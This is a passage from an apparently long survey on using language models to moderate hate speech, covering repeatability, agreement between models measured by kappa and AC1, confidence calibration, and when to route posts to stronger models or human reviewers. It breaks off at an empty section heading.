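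A platform can use a fixed version of a model only as long as the provider offers it. Waibl and colleagues couldn't repeat their tests of Grok 4.1 Fast because xAI had retired it. A platform that runs an open model on its own machines avoids this problem and also controls the serving software, but it has to pay for the machines and may have to accept a weaker model.

Another remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer. The table shows how often two such majority votes would disagree if random sampling were the only source of variation.

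| Chance of "Yes" in one run | One answer each | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 47% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |

Voting over repeated runs works well on fairly clear posts but poorly on borderline ones, which cause most of the problems. It is also wasteful for a one-word verdict, because with enough votes the majority settles on the more probable answer, which temperature 0 returns in one run. Voting makes more sense when the model reasons before answering. A five-to-four split is also a useful sign that a person should look at the post.

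Taking the majority verdict over several runs can't remove an influence that all the runs share. When Xie and Alanwar had models judge each group of posts in nine different orders and took the majority, 52% to 60% of the flips remained, because each post still had the same neighbours. Even the majority over fifteen random groups differed from the verdict on the post alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Repeated runs of a badly worded prompt would likewise share any bias the wording causes, so the majority would keep it.

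Engineers can eliminate the rounding variation. Thinking Machines wrote software that does its sums in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the software produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A newer method, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so its overhead depends on how many there are. A platform could reserve it for removals, where an appeal may require reproducing the exact decision.

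### Repeatable but still arbitrary

Running a model at temperature 0 on a deterministic server guarantees only that the same text, prompt and model produce the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. A platform that removed every post with an even number of letters would also make perfectly repeatable decisions, but it would have no good reason for any of them.

Repeatability is still useful, partly because a reviewer can reproduce a disputed decision and investigate it. But it doesn't justify the settings that the platform froze. If Palla and colleagues' music service had adopted the concise prompt and kept it for years, the complaint that Black and colleagues describe would still apply to any request that the other prompt would have allowed. The company could answer that complaint only if it had a reason for choosing one prompt over the other.

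A better response is to find the posts whose verdict depends on such choices. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a range of reasonable wordings during development, and a platform could do the same with live posts by running several good prompts on each one and sending those with split verdicts to human reviewers. But if 4% to 5% of posts changed verdict, as in the Bluesky test, reviewers would have to read 40,000 to 50,000 posts per million, which is more than the roughly 33,000 that Gemini 3.5 Flash would flag at the rates measured on the same posts.

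## Whether different models agree with one another

Two platforms that use different models may reach opposite verdicts on the same post, even if each keeps its model, prompt and server fixed so that its own verdict never changes.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They tested four general-purpose models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the moderation endpoints that OpenAI and Mistral offer, and Perspective API. A program built each test sentence from "All" or "Some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and usually a call to act against the group. "Some Norlanders are criminals and we need to act now" would fit the pattern.

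This produced 958,500 hostile sentences, 318,750 positive ones and 60,000 neutral ones. The paper gives the total as 1,336,750, which is 500 less than their sum. The groups included races and religions, but also rich people, Boomers and Nazis, and some of the group names were slurs.

Fasching and Lelkes asked the four general-purpose models for a flag and a score from 1 to 10, without giving them a definition of hate speech. They compared all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint, and GPT-4o averaged 0.569.

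The gaps were wider for some groups. Hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.417 on OpenAI's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of scores across the seven systems was above 0.2. Those standard deviations may also include some variation between sentences, because the seven systems' averages for "woke people", one of the paper's main examples, have a standard deviation of only about 0.18.

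Scores varied least between models for sexual orientation, gender and race, and most for education level and interest groups such as animal rights activists. Similarly, Meta and YouTube both list race and sexual orientation as protected characteristics, but neither lists education level.

### Scores and verdicts

Two endpoints can score a sentence differently and still give the same verdict, or score it the same and give different verdicts, because their thresholds for flagging differ. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's endpoint flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. If OpenAI's gives a sentence 0.45 and Mistral's gives it 0.95, both flag it. If both give it 0.50, only OpenAI's flags it.

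The numbers also measure different things. The endpoints report confidence that a text breaks a rule, the prompted models rated how extreme it was, and Perspective API scored toxicity. Averaging them on one scale mixes estimates of how likely a violation is with estimates of how severe it is.

The same problem affects what the paper calls inconsistency within a system. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's endpoint spanned 0.014, compared with 0.747 for OpenAI's. But the hostile phrases ranged from calling a group "too sensitive" to calling for its extermination, so the wider spread could mean that OpenAI's endpoint distinguished between them, while Mistral's gave almost everything the top score.

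Fasching and Lelkes don't report how often the systems gave opposite verdicts on the same sentence. The closest evidence is a side test in which they ran ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, with the four general-purpose models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of judges. Each model's verdicts were consistent across the prompts, with an alpha above 0.9, but the models disagreed substantially with one another.

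Some of those ten prompts contained definitions of hate speech, so the lack of a definition in the main test probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. The side test also suggests that the definitions had little effect on these models, which is a concern for a platform that wants to apply its own definition.

### Thresholds that differ by group

The four general-purpose models returned a flag and a score for each sentence. Fasching and Lelkes fitted a logistic curve to the flags and used its midpoint to estimate each model's threshold, the score at which it started flagging sentences about each group. Claude and GPT-4o had thresholds of practically zero for some of the worst slurs, meaning they flagged nearly every sentence containing one. Mistral Large's threshold was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people.

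The paper treats these differences as possible bias, but many hate speech policies would produce some of them. A platform that protects race but not wealth should flag a moderately hostile sentence about Asians and leave up an equally hostile one about rich people. A platform that bans a slur should flag any sentence containing it, whatever the sentence's score.

A list of protected traits can't justify Mistral Large's different thresholds for Christians and Asians, since such lists normally include both religion and race. However, the estimates for slurs are uncertain because Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained them, and because a model that flags almost everything about a group leaves few unflagged sentences for estimating the threshold.

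### Praise for hated groups and praise with slurs

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's endpoint and Perspective API averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint flags at 0.629, so it can have flagged at most about 16% of these sentences, and possibly far fewer.

Fasching and Lelkes count high scores on these sentences as false positives, including the scores above 0.99 that Mistral's endpoint gave to praise of white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same kind of praise at 0.02 or 0.03. But the definition behind Dynamically Generated Hate counts support for hateful organisations as hate speech, so Mistral's high scores are correct under it. The averages above 0.1 that Mistral's endpoint gave to praise of blind people and white-collar workers are harder to defend.

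The systems disagreed even more on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's scores fit a rule against using the word at all, while OpenAI's fit a rule against attacking people.

Published policies differ in the same way. *Policy Over Purpose* notes that ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs, while Llama Guard 3's prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, a rule that wouldn't cover a group's friendly use of a reclaimed slur. The paper tested eight language-model systems and Perspective API on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. None of the systems' judgments reliably matched those labels, and all the systems did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

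Part of that gap arises because the systems performed different tasks. Llama Guard 3 can only report whether a post is unsafe, and the researchers counted an "unsafe" result as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even though a post could be unsafe for some other reason.

### Commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about verdicts. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to five commercial services, using texts mostly written and labelled by people. These were the results on Civil Comments, a set of fairly long online comments.

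| | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language API | 58.4% | 1.8% |

On ToxiGen, where most of the hate is implicit, Google's service and Perspective API had similar accuracy (62.7% and 61.6%) but made different errors. Google's service flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones, while Perspective API flagged 1.2% and missed 75.4%. The two services therefore gave opposite verdicts on at least 39% of the texts.

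Some of that disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. Perspective API ranked a random hateful ToxiGen text above a random harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate. Changing the threshold would not have fixed Google's service on HateXplain, where it ranked the hateful text higher only 52% of the time, close to chance.

Even services that often disagree can fail the same people. All of the services missed a lot of implicit hate and wrongly flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of minority groups for those of majority groups in otherwise identical sentences, and found that "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Google's service was an extreme case of this reliance on group names, and labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic when only 200 were.

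Most of these services were older classifiers, and none received a platform's written policy, so the results are weak evidence of how much today's models would disagree if they all had the same rules.

### Newer models with the same rules

Models from 2025 and 2026 agree much more when they share a definition. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. On rudeness, the models matched Bluesky's labels for 84% to 91% of posts, similar to the 83% to 92% for which human moderators matched one another.

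For intolerance and threats, the models nearly always cleared posts that all the human moderators had judged harmless. The models differed more on posts that all the moderators had judged harmful. GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b caught substantially more of these than the other five models did.

Some of the agreement among GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 comes from a shared safety filter rather than from the models. Chou and colleagues ran all three through Microsoft's cloud service, whose filter blocked between 255 and 324 posts per model in the threats test. They counted every blocked post as a "yes".

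In their ModerationBench tests, Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's full policy and measured agreement between the models with Gwet's AC1. Agreement was lowest on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. AC1 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 was 0.78 on those posts and higher on the other sets. When the prompt instead contained typical past cases and only short label descriptions, AC1 between Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.82 on the moderated posts.

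These figures measure agreement between two models on 11 labels, which is harder to reach than agreement on safe or unsafe. With that many labels, chance agreement is low, so an AC1 of 0.78 means the models chose the same label for roughly four posts in five. Many of the disagreements were between similar labels, such as "sexual" and "porn".

Other differences would affect hate speech enforcement. Gemini sometimes chose "rude", and occasionally "safe", for posts that Gemma had labelled intolerant or threatening. Gemma labelled a crude insult to Christ "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of the language. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen, but agreed only weakly on which model had decided better (kappa 0.27). Many of these posts may have no clearly correct label.

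*Rating the Raters* (2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions about hateful comments. On the hate speech question, nine of the models agreed with one another more than the human raters did (an alpha of 0.861, compared with 0.662).

Models that agree with one another can still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models compared the coherence of replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.214 with human experts. A platform that treats agreement between two models as confirmation could miss a mistake they both make.

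### When AC1 and kappa differ

The gap between AC1 and kappa grows as violations become rarer. Suppose two models judge 1,000 posts and agree on 960. Each model flags 40 posts in the first column below and 500 in the second.

| | Each flags 4% | Each flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match | 96% | 96% |
| One model's flags that the other shares | 50% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

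In the first column, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 92.3%, mostly because both models label nearly every post "not hateful". AC1's estimate is 7.7%, so it counts most of these shared verdicts as real agreement. The two estimates always add to 100% when both models flag the same share of posts.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), six models labelled posts about US elections, and each called between 4.3% and 8.6% of them hate speech. Pairs of models agreed on 94.75% of posts on average. If two models each flagged 6.5% of posts, that level of agreement would give an AC1 of 0.94 and a kappa of about 0.57, and each would flag only about 60% of the posts the other flagged.

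Kappa can also understate how much models agree. If one model never flags anything and another flags 1% of posts, they agree on 99% of posts but their kappa is exactly zero. A low kappa is hard to interpret without the raw counts. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelled Bengali social media posts, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was below 0.39 for hateful content. The models may have had real difficulty with Bengali, but one default label also dominated their answers, which tends to lower kappa.

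High agreement on random Bluesky posts needs the same caution, because Majumdar and colleagues attribute it largely to the number of safe posts. Their precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged about 50 of the 1,000 random posts and Gemini about 33. The two models must therefore have disagreed on at least about 17 posts, although only about 27 broke the rules. For moderation, the most useful figure is the share of posts flagged by one model that another also flags, but few papers report it.

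### Separating missing definitions from different judgments

Two models can disagree because the prompt doesn't define hate speech, or because they apply the same definition differently. An experiment could separate these causes by giving several models the same posts, twice with no definition and twice with the same detailed policy.

Suppose two models disagree on 12% of posts without a definition and on 7% with the shared policy, and each disagrees with its own second run on 2%. Missing definitions would account for about 5 of the 12 percentage points, chance for about 2, and differences in judgment for the other 5 or so. The split is approximate because random changes can also cancel out a disagreement.

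Further checks would make the result easier to interpret.

- The researchers could give the models two policies that conflict, for example one that protects nationality and one that doesn't. A model that applies the policy should flag an insult to Norlanders only under the first. If it doesn't, the models may agree simply because they share the same built-in standard.
- Where the models return scores, the researchers could set the thresholds so that each model flags the same share of posts. Any disagreement that disappears came from one model being stricter. The rest comes from ranking the posts differently.
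- Trained moderators could judge the same posts under the same policy. If they disagree as often as the models do, the policy or the posts are probably to blame.

Even the annotators that Tonneau and colleagues trained had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50 when sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Across 14 labelling tasks in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with one another.

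Parts of this experiment have already been done. Paschalides and colleagues ran models on the same texts with and without a definition, but compared each model's answers with human labels, not with other models' answers. They also added descriptions of the labels along with the definition, so the effect of the definition alone is unclear. ModerationBench compared models with one another and found that adding detailed rules increased agreement between most pairs, while adding only the principles behind the rules made little difference. This suggests that vague rules cause some of the disagreement. But even the shortest prompt defined each label, so the tests can't show how much the models would disagree without any definition.

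### Fault or legitimate variety

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes objects that private companies decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard". But some inconsistency is reasonable. YouTube and Meta protect different groups, so they should sometimes reach different verdicts on the same post. A support forum may ban a slur that members of another community use among themselves.

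Differences like these are legitimate when a platform chose the rule and users can read it, but they are much harder to defend when the rule stays the same and the verdict changes because the platform switched vendors. Someone whose post was removed can't tell which has happened, because the large platforms don't make clear which models they use, as Fasching says in the same article. The platform may not know either. Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the services they tested gave customers little guidance on choosing a threshold, so a default setting can determine what the rule means in practice.

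Fasching and Lelkes recommend using common benchmarks with consistent thresholds across groups and combining several models to reduce the variation. Common benchmarks would help buyers, but identical thresholds for all 125 groups would override policies that deliberately protect only some groups. Combining models would reduce the effect of one vendor's peculiarities, but not of weaknesses the vendors share, such as reacting to the word "gay".

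Making every platform use the same standard would also bring back Creel and Hellman's worry about scale, because a writer whose posts every model misclassified would have no other platform to post on.

That argument doesn't apply within one platform, because all its users are subject to the same rules. A company that plans to change vendors could run the old and new models on the same live posts and have people review the ones where the verdicts differ. If the new model would remove posts that the written rules allow, the company can fix the prompt or threshold before anyone loses a post.

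## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

A platform can run one model on every post, attach a confidence score to each verdict, let the model decide the clear cases, and pay people to read the rest. This is cheaper than running two models on every post and reviewing their disagreements, because the platform pays for only one model.

Suppose a wrong decision costs a platform ten times as much as a human review, and reviewers are always right. Reviewing a verdict then saves money on average if the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the platform should review every verdict below 90% confidence. This rule works only if about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are correct.

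### Three ways to get a score

The simplest way to get an estimate of a model's confidence is to ask the model. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models give a verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

An operator can also measure confidence by repeating the question and counting the answers. If nine runs out of ten return "Yes", the confidence is 90%. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt or its examples between runs, so that the count reflected more than random sampling. This method makes use of the inconsistency between repeated answers, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

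The last option is to read the token probabilities, which gave "Yes" a probability of 0.625 on the Norlander post. Confidence here means confidence in the verdict, whether "Yes" or "No", so a 0.10 probability of "Yes" is a "No" verdict with 90% confidence.

Token probabilities are precise and take little compute to obtain, but some services don't provide them. Hu could read them from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini, a newer reasoning model, and had to use that model's own ratings instead.

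### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each verdict's confidence $c_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

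$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, which earlier measured how well scores separate hateful posts from harmless ones, can also measure how well confidence separates correct verdicts from mistakes. With $c_{+}$ for the confidence of a random correct verdict and $c_{-}$ for that of a random mistake,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{+} > c_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{+} = c_{-})$$

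A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 verdicts, all at 95% confidence, and 800 are correct. The ECE is 0.95 − 0.80, or 0.15. Restating every verdict at 80% confidence brings the ECE to zero, but because every verdict still has the same score, the scores don't help a reviewer find the 200 mistakes. A more useful model with the same overall accuracy might give 600 verdicts at 98% confidence and 400 at 53%, and be right at those rates.

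| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mistakes found by reviewing the 400 least confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 | About 80, by luck |
| All at 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | About 80, by luck |
| 600 at 98%, 400 at 53% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 188 |

A platform needs good ranking to decide which posts people should read first. It needs good calibration to decide where to stop.

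### Early results on hate speech

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three datasets of implied hate. Whichever method they used to estimate confidence, the scores clustered in a fixed band and hardly changed with the difficulty of the dataset. On Latent Hatred, for example, Mixtral's token probabilities were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 and its accuracy was 61%, which gave it a good expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048. This match was mostly a coincidence, because Mixtral's scores stayed low on ToxiGen even though the task was much easier, and its ECE rose to 0.220.

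GPT-3.5 shows the difference between ranking and calibration.

| GPT-3.5 | Latent Hatred: AUROC | Latent Hatred: ECE | ToxiGen: AUROC | ToxiGen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.054 | 0.788 | 0.144 |
| Repeated answers | 0.575 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.035 |
| Token probabilities | 0.667 | 0.151 | 0.959 | 0.045 |

On Latent Hatred, stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three but only slightly better than chance at picking out mistakes. This may be partly because the model could imitate the prompt's six worked examples, which all gave confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%. Token probabilities ranked verdicts best on both datasets. The 0.959 on ToxiGen is less impressive than it looks, since the test had only about 260 texts and GPT-3.5 got between 4 and 10 wrong with each prompt.

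Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on posts from HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. They asked what share of posts a system could decide alone at a chosen level of accuracy, starting with its most confident verdicts.

| Accuracy required | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | GPT-4, token probabilities | GPT-4, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
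| 85% | 88% of posts | 59% | 49% |
| 90% | 69% | 45% | 30% |
| 95% | 48% | 25% | Never reached |

The comparison favored RoBERTa, which had trained on about 42,000 posts from the same datasets. The researchers had also merged HateXplain's "offensive" and "hate speech" labels, but their prompt asked GPT-4 only about hate speech and didn't define it. GPT-4 would therefore be marked wrong for correctly saying that an offensive post wasn't hate speech. The gap between GPT-4's two columns is more informative because both use the same model and posts. Token probabilities again did better there.

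### Newer models

Hu tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks, including ToxiGen, and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a verdict by a number fitted on labelled examples. Changing the sampling temperature does the same calculation, but here it only rescales the reported score. A temperature of about 2.1 turns 95% confidence into 80%, as in the worked example. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a confidence of 99.9% becomes 68%.

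This cut the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It didn't change their verdicts or which ones they were most confident about, so it made mistakes no easier to find. The original confidence scores varied widely in how well they identified mistakes.

| | ECE before correction | Error rate on all texts | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
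| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

A buyer who compares models only on calibration can miss a large difference in how often they are wrong when more confident. Qwen and OLMo have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE). But if people reviewed the half of the texts on which each model was less confident, Qwen would get about one in 23 of the remaining texts wrong, and OLMo about one in four.

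Averages can also hide the mistakes that matter most for removal. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it wrongly flagged most of the harmless texts with high confidence. Automatic removal based on those scores would take down many harmless texts.

As in the older tests, token probabilities ranked verdicts better than stated confidence or repeated answers did for all six models. Stated confidence was better calibrated, but poor calibration is easier to correct afterwards than poor ranking. Services that hide token probabilities therefore withhold the more useful signal.

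It is unclear whether reasoning improves calibration. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that asking models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to reason step by step inflated their confidence and made calibration worse. Hu found the opposite with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason, which had an expected calibration error of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. Much of that improvement probably came from better verdicts, since accuracy rose from 54% to 82%.

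The most recent evidence comes from structured decision models, which return a confidence score with every answer. Mazzoni and Failla checked how often one such model, Jev, was right when its confidence was at least 0.8. Jev received five similar past cases with each post.

| | Accuracy on all posts | Posts with confidence of 0.8 or more | Accuracy on those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench, safe or unsafe | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
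| OLID, a set of tweets, offensive or not | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain, offensive or normal | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |

Jev's confidence is useful on all three datasets. On ModerationBench, people could catch about 69% of its mistakes by reviewing the 28% of posts below the confidence threshold. On HateXplain, they would have to review 52% of posts to catch about 64%. The same threshold leaves an error rate of about 6% on one dataset and 25% on another, so a platform can't copy a threshold from someone else's test.

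Another decision model, Laya, did much worse. On ModerationBench, its high-confidence verdicts were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 66.0% for all its verdicts, so verdicts picked at random would have been more accurate on average than those picked for high confidence.

Researchers have published little on how well the newest general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Sol, are calibrated on hate speech. A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated, since it can make fewer mistakes and still be just as confident about the ones it makes.

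### Sending doubtful posts to a stronger model or a person

A platform can send doubtful posts to a stronger model before paying a person to review them. Paschalides and colleagues tried this in an exploratory test with Laya, which is fast and runs on a platform's own hardware. They kept Laya's answers for the 80% of texts where its confidence was highest and used GPT-6 Sol's answers for the rest. Macro-F1 rose on all three datasets.

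The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the macro-F1 if a random 20% had been sent to Sol, assuming the score would move a fifth of the way from Laya's to Sol's.

| Macro-F1 | Laya alone | Sol alone | Least confident 20% sent to Sol | Random 20% sent to Sol (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated Hate | 0.658 | 0.897 | 0.729 | 0.71 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.721 | 0.69 |
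| HateXplain | 0.730 | 0.776 | 0.763 | 0.74 |

Sending Sol the texts where Laya is least confident seems to add two or three points over sending it a random selection. On Measuring Hate Speech, the combination does better than either model alone, presumably because Sol does better than Laya on those texts. It would also cut the bill for Sol by about 80%.

Referring texts to a stronger model helps only if that model does better on those texts. When the researchers sent the same share of HateXplain texts to GPT-5.6 Luna, macro-F1 fell to 0.714. They also didn't use separate data to choose how many texts to refer, so a platform would need to check the 20% figure on its own posts.

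Bachar and colleagues studied when to refer posts to people. They trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's verdict was right from the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers it could give: that it lacked evidence, or that the policy's definition didn't settle the case. "Typical Norlander" might need the first answer, because its meaning depends on the post it replies to. An insult to people who merely live in Norland might need the second if the policy doesn't specify whether nationality includes residence. The first kind should go to an experienced reviewer, and the second to whoever writes the policy.

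On English texts that OpenAI had labelled for hate, violence and other harms, the second model raised the AUROC for detecting GPT-4o-mini's mistakes from 0.836 to 0.935. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ranking worse on a set of videos.

The reported savings are also overstated. For GPT-4o-mini, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the second model, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. Their formula adds the cost of each mistake that gets through but also subtracts the cost of each mistake that reviewers catch, so it counts every caught mistake twice. The published figures imply that 148 reviews would catch about 100 of the 150 mistakes. The cost of those reviews plus the cost of the remaining 50 mistakes is about $123, only about $4 less than trusting every verdict.

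Review seems not worthwhile here because the researchers assumed that one review costs 64% as much as a mistake. If a wrongful removal costs far more than a few minutes of a reviewer's time, the same 148 reviews are well worth doing. A platform that wants to justify automation can easily do so by assigning a low value to its users' losses.

### When people are split

So far, a "correct" verdict has meant one that matches the label. Suppose that 60% of a platform's trained moderators would call a post hateful. If a dataset takes the majority vote of three moderators chosen at random, the label will be "hateful" about 65% of the time. Even a model that estimated the 60% figure exactly should therefore be only about 65% confident that the label is "hateful", and 95% would be overconfident.

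*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models are often overconfident when judging offensive language that annotators disagreed about. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models' uncertainty in content moderation doesn't fully match people's. Larger models were less confident overall, but more confident than smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen.

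*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared 29 models on three datasets. Model confidence was related to human disagreement, but the relationship was neither linear nor consistently in one direction. A low confidence score is therefore a hint that people might disagree, but it doesn't measure how much. Training models to reason may not help. According to *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, a common form of this training improves performance in general but makes models worse at predicting where annotators will disagree.

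Disagreement between models may be a better clue. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people. This supports running a second model on at least some posts, despite the cost.

Khurana and colleagues tried to include human disagreement in the confidence score. They trained small models to imitate individual annotators, combined the predictions to estimate how annotators would split on a post, and had the classifier abstain when its own probabilities were far from that split. The best versions also abstained when the classifier was uncertain. Otherwise, if a post divided people 50–50 and the classifier's probabilities were also 50–50, the two would match perfectly and the classifier would label the post instead of abstaining.

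On the main test, this did no better than using RoBERTa's confidence. It did better on new datasets, and on HateCheck the AUROC for telling correct verdicts and mistakes apart rose from 0.556 to 0.825. But the researchers picked the group of annotators that worked best for each new dataset, so a platform without labels to guide that choice might gain less.

A platform that knew exactly how annotators split on a post would still have to decide what to do with it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain posts that some annotators called hateful and others called merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, both annotators had highlighted largely the same words. They apparently saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Training a model on these disagreements made it suitably uncertain about such posts but no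 more accurate, because there was no reliable label to learn.

Sending these posts to one human reviewer replaces the model's guess with one person's opinion. It may still be worth doing, since the reviewer can look at the context and take responsibility for the decision, but nobody should treat that opinion as the truth when measuring the model's accuracy.

People may disagree about whether a post is hateful because they hold different opinions or because they are unsure. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators' ratings of their own confidence can separate the two. Two moderators who disagree may need more context if both are unsure, but if both are certain, the platform probably needs a clearer rule.

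For automatic removal, "90% confident" is most useful if it means that about nine in ten trained moderators applying the written policy would agree with the model. A platform could instead let one policy team settle every dispute and train the model to predict that team's rulings. High confidence would then be reasonable even for posts on which ordinary moderators disagree, but the platform would have to admit that it was enforcing the team's reading of the rule.

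### What would justify automatic removal

A good benchmark score doesn't show that a model's confidence can be trusted on a real feed, because calibration, like precision, depends on how common hate is. Suppose that 95% of the posts above a threshold are hateful in a test set where half of all posts are hateful. With the same recall and false alarm rate, only about 16% of the posts above that threshold would be hateful on a feed where 1% of all posts are. In the Twitter study, no threshold would have made automatic removal by the trained classifiers safe.

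A platform should therefore choose its threshold on one sample of live posts and test it on another. Choosing a threshold takes fairly few labelled texts. Paschalides and colleagues used 200 per dataset, and tuning raised Laya's macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.733 to 0.795 but slightly lowered it on Dynamically Generated Hate.

Proving that removals are nearly always right takes more work, but less than measuring how much hate the model misses, because moderators only have to read posts above the threshold. Several moderators should judge each post independently, with its context and without seeing the model's verdict. If they find no mistakes in 300 random posts, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they find three, the true rate could be almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 wrongly removed posts in a million removals.

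The platform would need a sample of that size for each language and each major target group, since a model's threshold can differ by group. Even if the overall error rate were 1%, the rate for posts in a minority dialect could be much higher. The platform would also have to repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt. Posts on which the moderators disagree should count against automatic removal, even if most of the moderators agree with the model.

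Testing has to continue once the system is running. If reviewers see only posts the model classified with low confidence, they will never see its high-confidence mistakes, and appeals will reveal only those that users contest. A platform that removes posts automatically should keep sending a random sample of those removals to reviewers, and raise the confidence threshold or switch off automatic removal if the error rate climbs.

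## Whether the written policy or the examples decide the case

A well-calibrated model can still apply the wrong rule. If a platform deletes nationality from its list of protected traits, the model may still flag insults based on nationality with 95% confidence because it learned in training that they are hate speech. The main attraction of policy-as-prompt is that a platform can change the model's decisions by editing the text, so it matters how far the text controls them.

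### Adding a definition

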